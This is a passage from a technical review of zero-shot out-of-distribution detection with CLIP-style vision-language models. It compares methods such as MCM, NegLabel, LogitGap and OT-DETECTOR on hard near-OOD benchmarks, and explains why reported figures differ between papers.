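Rozumnyi and colleagues found another source of hard images in ImageNet itself. The recent ReImageNet project relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 of them without an ImageNet class. Some of these show an object that belongs to no ImageNet class, although ImageNet's creators accepted it as an example of one. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet labels "electric ray".

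Two annotators independently judged whether each image was OOD, and a third joined them when they disagreed. For each image, they had a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and examples of the ID classes most likely to be confused with it. They accepted an image only if they could name what it showed and found no listed object anywhere in it. The resulting set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has 655 images from 522 classes.

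The annotators judged 962 of the other images to be ID after all and could not decide on 980. Even the label "no ImageNet class" was unreliable. ReImageNet had given 474 images this label, and the annotators confirmed 205 of them as OOD but found an object from a listed class in 197.

These images are hard in several ways. They come from the same collection as the ID images, people have already mistaken them for a listed class, and more than half (358) show a close relative of the class in their original label. With CLIP-B/16, the best of seven scores that use only class names accepted 87.0% of them as ID at the usual threshold. NegLabel, which also used 5,000 distant words, accepted 80.2%. When Rozumnyi and colleagues replaced these words with the names of about 20 close relatives of each ID class, written by GPT-5.4, the figure fell to 73.4%. With the correct names of the 522 OOD classes,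 it fell to 33.6%.

They repeated the comparison on other test sets. The table shows FPR95 averaged over eight vision-language models, most of them larger than CLIP-B/16.

| Test set | Distant words | Close relatives | Both | Correct OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | not available |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| SSB-hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
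| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

Close relatives help most on Fi-ImageNet-1k but greatly worsen detection on Places, whose scenes they seldom describe. The combination works best on SSB-hard and NINCO. This qualifies the result from ANTS, where look-alikes for every ID class did worse than distant words on near-OOD images. The two experiments use different models, and Rozumnyi and colleagues request 20 names per class, compared with five in ANTS. But the table also shows that the best choice of words varies among "near-OOD" sets.

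The last column suggests that finding the right words is a larger obstacle on these sets than the image vectors. SSB-hard still has a much higher error rate than NINCO when the detector is given the correct names. Images of listed classes in SSB-hard may account for part of this difference, since a detector may still accept those images after the names of OOD classes are added.

### Why the same method gets different figures

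Three papers report different near-OOD AUROCs for MCM, about 60%, 64% and 69%, although all three use SSB-hard and NINCO with the full ImageNet class list. The lowest is in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026), which introduces a test-time method called CoEvo. The table compares AUROC in the three papers.

| Paper | MCM, near | MCM, far | NegLabel, near | NegLabel, far |
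|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* | 60.1% | 84.8% | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| Noda and colleagues | 63.7% | 90.5% | 70.4% | 94.8% |
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | 68.9% | 91.3% | 73.2% | 94.7% |

NegLabel's far-OOD figures are almost identical across the papers, which suggests that the papers used the same CLIP model and very similar data. If so, the differences must come mostly from how they ran the methods and combined the results.

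The difference between 64% and 69% probably comes from how the two OOD sets are averaged. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues calculate an AUROC for each set and take the average, so SSB-hard and NINCO count equally. Noda and colleagues merge the sets before calculating the AUROC, which weights each set by its number of images, and SSB-hard supplies 89% of them.

A rough calculation shows that this is enough. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured an AUROC of 75.1% on NINCO for zero-shot CLIP with its usual temperature. If MCM's figure is about the same, its average of 68.9% implies 62.7% on SSB-hard. The weighted average is then

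0.893 × 62.7% + 0.107 × 75.1% ≈ 64.0%

which is close to Noda and colleagues' 63.7%.

Merging test sets instead of averaging their scores can change the gap between two methods, because it affects some methods more than others. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports an AUROC for InterNeg of 80.2% on SSB-hard and 84.2% on NINCO, which average 82.2%. Merging the two sets would lower this to 80.7%, a loss of 1.5 points, compared with about five for MCM.

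Merging does not explain the 60% figure, because MCM's far-OOD AUROC in the same table is also about six points lower than in the other two papers. Temperature is one possible cause. Over the five OpenOOD sets, De la Jara and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 81.9% for MCM at a temperature of 1 and 78.1% for the same formula at CLIP's usual temperature. They call the second version MSP, but Rozumnyi and colleagues call the score MCM even at a temperature of 0.01. If the near and far figures in the CoEvo table are plain averages, MCM's AUROC over the five sets is 74.9%, and a lower temperature would account for only about half of the difference from 81.9%.

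The prompts or class names probably differed too. Classification accuracy depends on these but not on the temperature or on how a paper combines OOD sets. ImageNet accuracy was 66.3% for MCM in the CoEvo table, compared with 67.1% for De la Jara and colleagues and 67.0% for Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. NegLabel's accuracy in the CoEvo table was 66.8%, so the two methods in that table probably used different text too. But an accuracy difference of less than one point does not show that the prompt caused a nine-point difference in AUROC, so the low figure remains partly unexplained.

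Zhu and colleagues report the same near-OOD AUROC (60.1%) and FPR95 (79.0%) for MCM as the CoEvo table, and their AdaNeg figures match it too. Separate experiments seldom agree this closely, so both papers probably took these results from a common source. If so, their agreement is not evidence that 60.1% is right. But for NegLabel, Zhu and colleagues report 76.9% rather than 75.2%, so their table may combine copied results with new ones.

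Results from methods that use a language model can also vary from run to run. Rozumnyi and colleagues generated EOE's negative labels 30 times with the same prompt. EOE's FPR95 on NINCO averaged 46.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points, so its published results could easily differ by ten points between two careful studies.

Results from different papers should therefore not be ranked together. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report 68.9% for MCM, which is higher than the 67.9% Noda and colleagues report for EOE, but EOE leads MCM by four points in Noda and colleagues' own comparison. It is safer to compare methods within one table, and safest if the same researchers ran every method with the same model, prompts and data. The gap between two methods can still differ widely from table to table. NegLabel's near-OOD lead over MCM is 15.1 points in the CoEvo paper but only 4.3 in Humblot-Renaux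 and colleagues' paper. The larger lead, like the similar one Zhu and colleagues report, is probably due in large part to an unusually weak run of MCM.

In the CoEvo table, recent progress is much clearer on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones. CoEvo starts from NegLabel's words and updates its examples of unknown content during testing. This reduced far-OOD FPR95 from 23.7% to 15.2%. On the near-OOD sets, FPR95 fell from 69.5% to 64.6%, but AUROC rose only from 75.2% to 75.4%.

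The results of even a fair comparison on ImageNet may not hold for another class list. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors with 17 ID datasets, and each detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of them. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. NegLabel's selection of negative labels hardly adapts to the class list, since about nine in ten of the words it chose for other datasets were the same as for ImageNet.

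## Changes of class and changes of appearance

A common explanation for these failures is that semantic similarity misses a "distributional shift" between known and unknown images. The term can mean a change of class (semantic shift), which a detector of new classes should flag, or a change of appearance (covariate shift), which it should ignore.

### New classes and classification errors

The right response also depends on whether the detector is meant to find unlisted classes (new-class detection) or the classifier's errors (failure detection). Researchers use the same scores for both tasks. For example, *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) lists MCM among the scores for catching a model's errors.

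Suppose "dalmatian" is on the list and "Great Pyrenees" is not. The table gives the correct decision for each purpose.

| Image | Classifier's answer | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink drawing of a dalmatian | dalmatian | accept | accept |
| Ink drawing of a dalmatian | teapot | accept | reject |
| Photograph of a Great Pyrenees | dalmatian | reject | reject |

If the classifier mislabels the drawing as a teapot, a low score is a false alarm for someone looking for new classes but a useful warning for someone looking for errors. For the Great Pyrenees, a low score is correct for both purposes, because the breed is not on the list and any label the classifier chooses will be wrong.

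Changing the list of classes can also change whether a score is correct. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American Eskimo dog that CLIP mistakes for a Siberian husky with a high MCM score. If both breeds are on the list, the high score is correct for new-class detection but wrong for failure detection. If only the husky is listed, the score is wrong for both.

Training a classifier to be less certain can improve detection but make classification less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 while teaching it to be unsure about a second collection of images. The network got better at detecting images from most of the new-class test sets, but its accuracy on known classes with an altered appearance fell by more than 10%.

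### The ImageNet-OOD study

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test which of the two shifts detectors respond to. They started from ImageNet-21K to limit differences in appearance, then removed ImageNet's 1,000 classes and all their broader and narrower terms. They also removed every kind of organism, because WordNet's categories for living things overlap unpredictably.

This left 5,074 classes. They considered only those that share a parent with an ImageNet class, as "oven" and "coffee maker" do with "microwave". They then spent about 26 hours selecting unambiguous classes and removing mislabelled images. The finished dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It contains no unknown animals or plants, so it cannot test cases like the Great Pyrenees.

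The study covers nine detectors and 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The baseline detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the classifier's confidence in its answer and is the counterpart of MCM. Some of the other detectors, such as MaxLogit and Energy, use the classifier's outputs before the softmax. Others, such as ViM and ReAct, also use its internal features.

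Yang and colleagues compared the two shifts using ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of known classes, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of new classes. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets by the images' distance from the closest ImageNet photograph, then measured how well detectors on a ResNet-50 separated each subset from ImageNet. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the renditions more readily than the photographs of new classes.

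For Energy, the fitted lines predict an AUROC of about 86% for the renditions and 77% for the new classes at a distance of zero, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The difference for MSP was not significant. Because the lines can have different slopes, Energy's gap may differ from nine points at the distances that real images have.

Low scores for renditions might be justified if the classifier gets many of them wrong, so Yang and colleagues also looked at just the images that the classifier named correctly. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many of these correctly classified images it rejected.

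| Detector | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-C, corrupted | ImageNet-R, renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| MaxLogit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |

These rejections are wrong for both purposes, because the images show known classes and the classifier recognised them. ViM rejected a larger share of the corrupted images than of the new classes it was supposed to find. This result is stronger evidence than the matched distances because it does not depend on a measure of similarity.

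For example, a photograph of an ostrich originally had Energy, ViM and ReAct scores that were each higher than those of 99% of ImageNet-OOD images. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the three scores exceeded those of only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% of the images, respectively.

They also tested five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector that uses it should have an AUROC of about 50% on any test set. This was true for ImageNet-OOD, which suggests that its images look much like ImageNet's. But the detectors tended to classify severely blurred images as OOD, and very noisy images and renditions as ID.

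The scores can therefore vary with appearance even when a network has learned nothing about classes. This does not explain the results for trained networks, because they tend to give the renditions low scores rather than high ones.

### Why newer detectors seemed better

On OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source than ImageNet's, ViM's average AUROC was 4.3 points higher than MSP's. ASH-B, another feature-based detector, beat MSP by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM matched MSP, ASH-B was 0.3 points behind, and no detector beat MSP by more than 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP and found that ViM tended to reject images that resembled textures, while ASH-B tended to reject images that contained text.

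MaxLogit kept a small lead over MSP in new-class detection on ImageNet-OOD, but in failure detection it was 2.8 points behind. The reason becomes clear when the AUROC is split by whether the classifier names the ID image correctly. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

overall AUROC = a × AUROC for correctly named ID images + (1 − a) × AUROC for misnamed ID images

Against ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an AUROC of 86.9% for correctly classified images and 54.7% for misclassified ones, while MaxLogit had 86.3% and 61.8%. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, this gives an overall AUROC of 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for MaxLogit. MaxLogit's entire gain comes from the misclassified images.

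This is an improvement for someone who only wants to find new classes, because a misclassified dalmatian still belongs to a known class. But it makes the score worse at catching errors. MaxLogit's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 77.7%, compared with 86.4% for MSP.

Uncertainty about the class name can also lower the scores of ID images that contain several known objects. Li, Lu and colleagues tested ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one label. Scores based on uncertainty separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

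### Does CLIP respond to appearance in the same way?

Yang and colleagues' detectors had no access to class names as text, and their networks learned only from ImageNet photographs. CLIP's training set covers a much wider range of images, so drawings and renditions are probably less unusual for it.

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with a CLIP model much larger than CLIP-B/16. The researchers kept the OOD sets the same and replaced ImageNet's ordinary photographs with altered versions of the known classes. The table combines their AUROCs against ImageNet-OOD with those of Yang and colleagues. NegLabel uses 40,000 negative labels here instead of the usual 10,000.

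| ID images | MSP, classifiers | ViM, classifiers | MCM, CLIP | NegLabel, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 79.8% | 79.8% | 89.7% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4% | 31.8% | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| ImageNet-R, renditions | 48.0% | 35.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-C, corrupted | 55.5% | 46.4% | 70.8% | 81.0% |

The classifiers usually scored a photograph of a new class higher than a sketch of a known one, whereas CLIP usually scored the sketch higher, as it should. The finding that detectors respond more to appearance than to class therefore does not hold for CLIP in this strong form. The comparison does not show that text is the reason, because the CLIP model was also larger and had different training data.

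Changes of appearance do affect CLIP, however. MCM lost 11 points on renditions and 19 on corrupted images. Its average FPR95 over six OOD sets rose from 35.2% with ordinary photographs to 68.3% with renditions and 90.0% with corrupted images. These figures assume a new threshold for each version of the ID images. If a user kept the threshold for ordinary photographs, the detector would instead wrongly reject more images of known classes.

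Lee and colleagues found CLIP-based detection fairly resistant to image noise, but they corrupted both the ID and OOD images. Adaloglou and colleagues altered only the ID images, so any effect of corruption on the score directly reduced the separation between ID and OOD images. Varying the appearance of both can also hurt detection, as Noda and colleagues found when they measured lower AUROCs on ImageNet-FS-X.

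NegLabel was much more stable than MCM. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute its good results on sketches and renditions to its use of the class names. This may explain its lead over their own method, ClusterMine, which is not given the names. But MCM uses the same names, so NegLabel's lead over MCM must have another cause, probably the added words or the sum over class names.

ClusterMine derives its class names from unlabelled ID photographs. It sorts the photographs into 4,000 clusters, finds the WordNet word that CLIP most often matches to those in each cluster, and uses the remaining words as negative labels. On corrupted images, its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was 83.8%, higher than NegLabel's. The disadvantage is that the known classes depend on the photographs rather than on the user's choice.

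### LogitGap and the pattern of similarities

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested zero-shot scores with CLIP-B/16 on ImageNet-OOD, NINCO and ImageNet-O, three sets chosen to emphasise changes of class. They started from each image's similarities to all the class names. On average, ImageNet photographs had a similarity of 0.308 to the best-matching name and 0.173 to the others. For iNaturalist, the figures were 0.265 and 0.179, so the best match stood out less.

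Their score, LogitGap, measures how far the best match exceeds the next-best ones. With the similarities sorted from highest to lowest,

LogitGap = s₁ − (s₂ + … + s_N) / (N − 1)

For long class lists, N defaults to 20% of the names, which is 200 for ImageNet. If LogitGap used every name, it would rank images by the difference between the highest similarity and the average, as De la Jara and colleagues' approximation of MCM does. With N at 993, the two methods had nearly the same FPR95 on NINCO, 79.65% for LogitGap and 79.67% for MCM. The improvement therefore comes from leaving out the names that match worst.

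An invented example with six names shows why this can help. Each image has one best match, two close alternatives and three distant names.

| Image | Best match | Close alternatives | Distant names | Gap to all others | Gap to close alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian (ID) | 0.30 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.14 each | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Great Pyrenees (OOD) | 0.29 | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.10 each | 0.128 | 0.035 |

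The Great Pyrenees matches several dog breeds about equally well but matches the distant names unusually badly, so averaging over all the names hides the near-tie among the breeds. LogitGap would not help if the Great Pyrenees matched only "dalmatian" well. It can also lower the score of an ID image whose class resembles many others on the list.

With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the ID list, LogitGap did better than MCM on all three sets:

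| OOD set | MCM, FPR95 | LogitGap, FPR95 | MCM, AUROC | LogitGap, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 79.7% | 76.8% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| ImageNet-O | 75.9% | 72.4% | 79.5% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 81.0% | 76.4% | 78.3% | 80.0% |

On the far-OOD sets, average FPR95 barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.4%. This fits the example, because LogitGap should help most when an unknown image has several close alternatives on the list. But the gains are modest, and LogitGap still accepted about three quarters of the hard images. On ImageNet-OOD, MaxLogit had a slightly lower FPR95 than LogitGap, at 75.9%. Liang and colleagues chose the 20% setting after seeing it work well on these same test sets, so the gains may be a little smaller elsewhere.

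The LogitGap paper attributes the method's advantage to information that the softmax discards, and offers a theorem that LogitGap accepts no more OOD images than MCM if the temperature is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this is 1,998, while MCM normally uses 1. The proof requires an even higher temperature than the theorem states, at least 2(K − 1) × λ / (λ − 1/K), where λ is MCM's threshold. As the temperature rises, λ approaches 1/K and the requirement rises too, so no temperature meets it. The theorem also concerns the version of LogitGap that uses all the class names, which performs almost exactly like MCM.

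In another experiment, Liang and colleagues count sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes as OOD, along with ImageNet-A, a set of photographs of known classes that classifiers often get wrong. Adding LogitGap to Bai and colleagues' method, trained with one image per class, raised average AUROC from 79.8% to 81.1%. This change makes the detector worse for someone who wants to find new classes, because it is now more likely to reject images of known classes.

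### Two different reasons for failure

When the new classes come from the same source as the known ones, conventional detectors lose a cue that helped them on earlier benchmarks. ViM and ASH-B lose their leads in this setting, which is good evidence of this. Without the cue, the detectors' lack of information about classes also becomes apparent. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs from the same dataset. The training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat, and a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

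CLIP has learned about both animals, but text matching still fails because the class names provide too little information to separate a listed class from an unlisted relative. Changes of appearance also affect the score, but they can't account for the errors on photographs that look like ImageNet's own. Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests with the correct OOD names suggested that CLIP's image vectors contain much of the missing information.

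A signal that responds to unfamiliar appearance could therefore improve results on OOD sets from another source but also cause more false alarms on drawings and damaged images of known classes. It would do little to help detect a Great Pyrenees photographed in the same way as the dalmatians.

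## Using optimal transport to measure distributional discrepancy

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case, in *OT-DETECTOR*, that zero-shot detectors concentrate on matching each image with the class names and overlook distributional discrepancies, which are differences between whole sets of embeddings. Their detector uses a mathematical method called optimal transport to compare all the test images with all the class names at once.

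A set of images can contain information that no single image does. If a quarter of the test images match "jay" better than any of 999 other names, some of those images are probably not jays. MCM cannot use this information because it scores each image separately.

### How optimal transport works

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move goods from one group of places to another. Suppose two bakeries have 50 loaves each, one café needs 60 loaves and another needs 40. Delivery to the first café costs 1 per loaf from either bakery. Delivery to the second costs 3 per loaf from the first bakery and 2 from the second. Every loaf is cheaper to send to the first café, but that café needs only 60, so the other 40 must go to the second. The cheapest plan sends those 40 from the second bakery, for a total cost of 140.

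In OOD detection, the test images replace the bakeries, the class names replace the cafés, and the loaves become shares of a total mass of 1. A transport plan is a table whose entry p_ij is the mass sent from image i to class name j. If c_ij is the cost per unit of mass, the optimal plan minimises the sum of p_ij × c_ij over all images and names. The mass leaving each image or arriving at each name must equal the weight of that image or name. The minimum total cost measures how far apart the two sets are. When the costs are distances, it is a Wasserstein distance.

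Exact solutions take a long time to compute for large sets, so researchers usually add an entropy term, which favours plans that spread the mass more evenly. Sinkhorn's algorithm then finds the plan quickly by rescaling the rows and columns of the table in turn until their sums match the required weights.

### OT-DETECTOR's two scores

Liu and colleagues give each of the n test images a weight of 1/n and each of the K class names a weight of 1/K, on the grounds that the true frequencies are unknown. The cost of moving mass from an image to a name is one minus their cosine similarity. Each image then gets two scores from the optimal plan:

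- The semantic score is the largest mass that the image sends to any one class name.
- The distribution score is one minus the image's transport cost, which is the sum of p_ij × c_ij over the class names.

The final score is α × semantic score + (1 − α) × distribution score, with α between 0 and 1. Higher scores indicate ID images.

The example below uses invented similarities, two classes and no entropy term. Each of the three photographs has a weight of 1/3, and each class name must receive a total weight of 1/2.

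| Photograph | Similarity to "jay" | Similarity to "tractor" | Mass to "jay" | Mass to "tractor" | Semantic score | Distribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay (ID) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.767 |
| Tractor (ID) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.767 |
| Magpie (OOD) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.743 |

The jay and the magpie both match "jay" best, but their combined mass is 2/3 and that name can receive only 1/2. The remaining 1/6 must go to "tractor". Moving it from the jay would add 0.12 per unit of mass to the cost, while moving it from the magpie adds only 0.10, so the optimal plan splits the magpie's mass equally between the two names. The magpie's transport cost is therefore 0.72/6 + 0.82/6 = 0.257, compared with 0.70/3 = 0.233 for the jay. MCM also ranks the magpie last, but its score of 0.525 is only slightly below the jay's 0.530.

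Now suppose the third photograph is a second, slightly blurred jay with the same similarities as the magpie. The costs are the same, so the plan splits the blurred jay as it split the magpie, and the jay gets the same low scores. The detector flags it because the method assumes that the two classes are equally common, but there are two jays and one tractor.

The opposite error is also possible. If the batch contains the jay, the magpie and two tractors, each photograph has a weight of 1/4, and the two birds together have exactly the 1/2 assigned to "jay". All of the magpie's mass then goes to "jay", so its semantic score is the same as that of the ID images. Its distribution score is 0.820, against 0.825 for the others. Whether the magpie stands out therefore depends on how many tractors are in the batch.

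### Refining the image with crops

Before computing the transport plan, Liu and colleagues replace each image vector with a combination of vectors from parts of the image. They call this semantic-aware content refinement. It has four steps:

1. CLIP predicts a class for the whole image from the ID list.
2. The method takes 256 random crops of different sizes and discards those for which CLIP predicts a different class.
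3. For each remaining crop, it calculates the margin, which is the highest similarity to a class name minus the second highest.
4. It keeps the 20 crops with the largest margins, adds up their image vectors with the margins as weights, and rescales the result to length one.

For an ID image, this tends to remove the background and keep the object. For a hard OOD image, it selects the parts that most resemble the wrongly predicted class. In one example, CLIP mistook a bird from an unlisted class for a jay, and the best crop shows mainly the tail. Liu and colleagues argue that such a fragment matches the class name less well than a whole jay does. In another of their examples, cropping raised a jay's similarity to "a photo of a Jay" from 0.338 to 0.353 and lowered a hard OOD bird's from 0.269 to 0.258.

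Choosing crops with large margins could also make detection worse. It makes a magpie's match with "jay" stand out more from the other names, and a match that stands out more raises the MCM score, so the image looks more like ID. The crops help only if the overall similarity to "jay" falls enough to compensate, or if ID images gain more than OOD images do.

### Results on the usual and hard tests

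With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the ID list, OT-DETECTOR had an average FPR95 of 23.65% on the four usual OOD sets, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel and 42.74% for MCM. NegLabel was clearly better on iNaturalist, at 1.91% against 7.91%. OT-DETECTOR did better on the two sets of scenes, with 16.18% against 20.53% on SUN and 27.43% against 35.59% on Places. The two were almost equal on Textures. When OT-DETECTOR also used NegLabel's prompt, "The nice", its average fell to 21.48%. Across all the prompts Liu and colleagues tried, the average ranged from 21.37% to 26.59%.

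Their hard tests are the small ImageNet splits from Ming and colleagues. The table gives FPR95.

| ID classes | OOD classes | MCM | NegLabel | OT-DETECTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20 | 5.00% | 5.10% | 2.50% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 16.99% | 4.60% | 3.78% |
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-100 | 2.29% | 1.68% | 3.06% |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | 66.37% | 40.20% | 22.60% |

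Nearly nine tenths of OT-DETECTOR's average lead over NegLabel comes from the last task. This is the only one of the four that is still difficult for the older methods, so the improvement there matters. OT-DETECTOR achieved most of it without crops, with an FPR95 of 32.65% on this task, about half of MCM's. Adding crops reduced FPR95 to 24.42%, and requiring them to have the same predicted class as the whole image reduced it further to 22.60%.

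The composition of the test may help explain why optimal transport does so well here. Suppose every class has 50 test images. The 100 ID classes and ten OOD classes then provide 5,500 images, so each class name is assigned a mass of 55. If all 50 images of an unlisted bird match "jay" along with the 50 real jays, 100 images match that name, and a mass of 45 must be moved to other names. Because the ID classes are exactly the same size, even a small excess is a sign of OOD images. In an ordinary random sample, a class expected to have 50 images would often have seven more or fewer by chance.

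OT-DETECTOR did worse than MCM when the ID list had ten classes and the OOD set had 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that ten names provide too little information to select useful crops. Another possible reason is that OOD images greatly outnumber ID images in this test. All the mass must still go to the ten names, so most of what they receive comes from OOD images, which may displace ID images.

### What the batch adds to the similarities

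The transport costs contain no new information about an image, because they are the same image-text similarities that MCM uses, subtracted from one. Liu and colleagues use an entropy term with a strength of ε = 90. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and name j, the solution then has the form

p_ij = (1/n) × w_j exp(ε s_ij) / [w₁ exp(ε s_i1) + … + w_K exp(ε s_iK)]

The weights w₁ to w_K are the same for every image in the batch. Sinkhorn's algorithm adjusts them until each name receives a mass of 1/K, so names that attract too many images get a low weight.

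Apart from these weights and the constant 1/n, the formula is a softmax with a temperature of 1/90, about 0.011. The semantic score is therefore MCM at roughly CLIP's usual temperature, with a correction for how strongly the batch as a whole matches each class name. In the magpie example, this softer plan would send about 40% of the magpie's mass and 10% of the jay's to "tractor".

The distribution score has a similar interpretation. Each image sends out a total mass of 1/n, so

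distribution score = 1 − (1 − s̄_i) / n

where s̄_i is the average of the image's similarities, weighted by the share of its mass that goes to each name. Ranking images by the distribution score is the same as ranking them by this average. For an image that sends nearly all its mass to its best match, the average is close to the highest similarity, which is the score that MaxLogit uses.

Two images with the same similarities in the same batch therefore get the same scores, as the blurred jay and the magpie did in otherwise identical batches. Once the batch has fixed the class weights, the limit on scores built from similarities still applies to OT-DETECTOR, because the other images affect the scores only through those K weights. Crops can add information that the vector of the whole image does not contain, because they change the image vector and hence the similarities.

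The method measures the discrepancy between ID and OOD images only indirectly. It has no set of ID images, so it uses the class names as substitutes, and the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings adds to the transport cost of every image. If all of each image's mass went to its best match, the average similarities that Liang and colleagues measured would give a cost per unit of mass of 0.692 for ImageNet photographs and 0.735 for iNaturalist. Most of the cost is common to both groups, and only the small difference helps to separate them.

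### The ablation

Liu and colleagues tested each part of the method with 1,000 ImageNet classes and the four usual OOD sets.

| Score | FPR95, whole images | AUROC, whole images | FPR95, with crops | AUROC, with crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.74% | 90.77% | 38.67% | 91.31% |
| Distribution score | 43.76% | 90.94% | 29.25% | 93.74% |
| Semantic score | 31.30% | 92.07% | 27.88% | 93.28% |
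| Both transport scores | 29.54% | 92.92% | 23.65% | 94.49% |

On whole images, the distribution score does no better than MCM. We would expect a clear improvement if semantic matching failed mainly because it ignores a distributional signal and this score measured that signal. The large gain comes from the semantic score. Its temperature is unlikely to be the reason, since De la Jara and colleagues found that MCM does worse at a low temperature on the OpenOOD sets. The correction for popular class names is a more likely cause. The names of the two scores are misleading, because the semantic score also depends on the whole batch and benefits more from it.

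However, MCM may be too demanding a baseline for the distribution score. The closest simple alternative, the highest similarity without a softmax, had an average FPR95 of 69.1% in Ming and colleagues' experiments on the same OOD sets. The distribution score's 43.76% is a large improvement on that. Some of the improvement may come from averaging over several names, which lowers the score of an image with no clear best match, and some from the class weights.

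Crops reduce FPR95 by 14.5 points for the distribution score but by only 3.4 points for the semantic score and 4.1 points for MCM. This fits the method's preference for crops with a large margin. In these crops, the best match stands out for both ID and OOD images, so scores that depend on its lead over other names improve little. The distribution score depends mainly on how high the similarities are, which should differ between a whole jay and a magpie's tail. Score plots from Liu and colleagues also show that the crops raise the scores of ID images considerably, so part of the gain comes from a higher threshold, as with GL-MCM.

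Another explanation for the benefit of combining the two scores is that the distribution score restores some of the level of the best match, which MCM discards. This effect does not require transport. When De la Jara and colleagues added only the level to MCM, without transport, average FPR95 over five benchmark tasks fell from 42.6% to 32.0%, while adding random noise instead raised it to 54.1%. The level accounted for 81% of the errors that their full method corrected with CLIP. The published ablation does not test replacing the transport plan with an ordinary softmax while keeping both scores, which would show how much the batch contributes.

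### Choosing the weight of each score

For the final results, Liu and colleagues chose a different α for each OOD set: 0.3 for iNaturalist, 0.2 for SUN, 0 for Places and 0.6 for Textures. With α at 0, the detector reported for Places uses only the distribution score. The table shows FPR95 for some fixed values of α, with averages calculated from the results for the individual sets.

| α | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
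|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (distribution only) | 10.45% | 18.45% | 27.43% | 60.67% | 29.25% |
| 0.2 | 8.10% | 16.18% | 27.44% | 49.27% | 25.25% |
| 0.4 | 8.05% | 17.00% | 29.22% | 44.73% | 24.75% |
| 0.6 | 8.53% | 18.63% | 31.28% | 43.07% | 25.38% |
| 1 (semantic only) | 10.44% | 22.07% | 35.83% | 43.19% | 27.88% |
| Chosen for each set | 7.91% | 16.18% | 27.43% | 43.07% | 23.65% |

A user would have to choose one value in advance. The best fixed value in the experiment, 0.4, reduces OT-DETECTOR's lead over NegLabel from 1.75 points to 0.65, and its average AUROC is then 94.20%, practically the same as NegLabel's 94.21%. Even this comparison slightly favours OT-DETECTOR, because 0.4 was identified as the best value from the test results. But the benefit of combining the scores does not depend on precise tuning, since every fixed value from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a lower average FPR95 than either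 score alone.

Each score's influence also depends on how much it differs between images, not only on α. In the magpie example, the two birds differ by 0.167 in semantic score and 0.023 in distribution score, so with α at 0.5, the semantic score contributes about seven times as much to the difference in the final score.

### Dependence on batch size

OT-DETECTOR cannot judge a single image, because an image alone in its batch must send a mass of 1/K to each of the K class names, whatever it shows. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and report how the results depend on batch size.

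| Images per batch | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60.35% | 86.56% |
| 64 | 46.21% | 89.62% |
| 128 | 42.76% | 90.33% |
| 256 | 39.58% | 91.05% |
| 512 | 36.22% | 91.82% |
| 1,024 | 32.67% | 92.45% |
| 2,048 | 28.96% | 93.19% |
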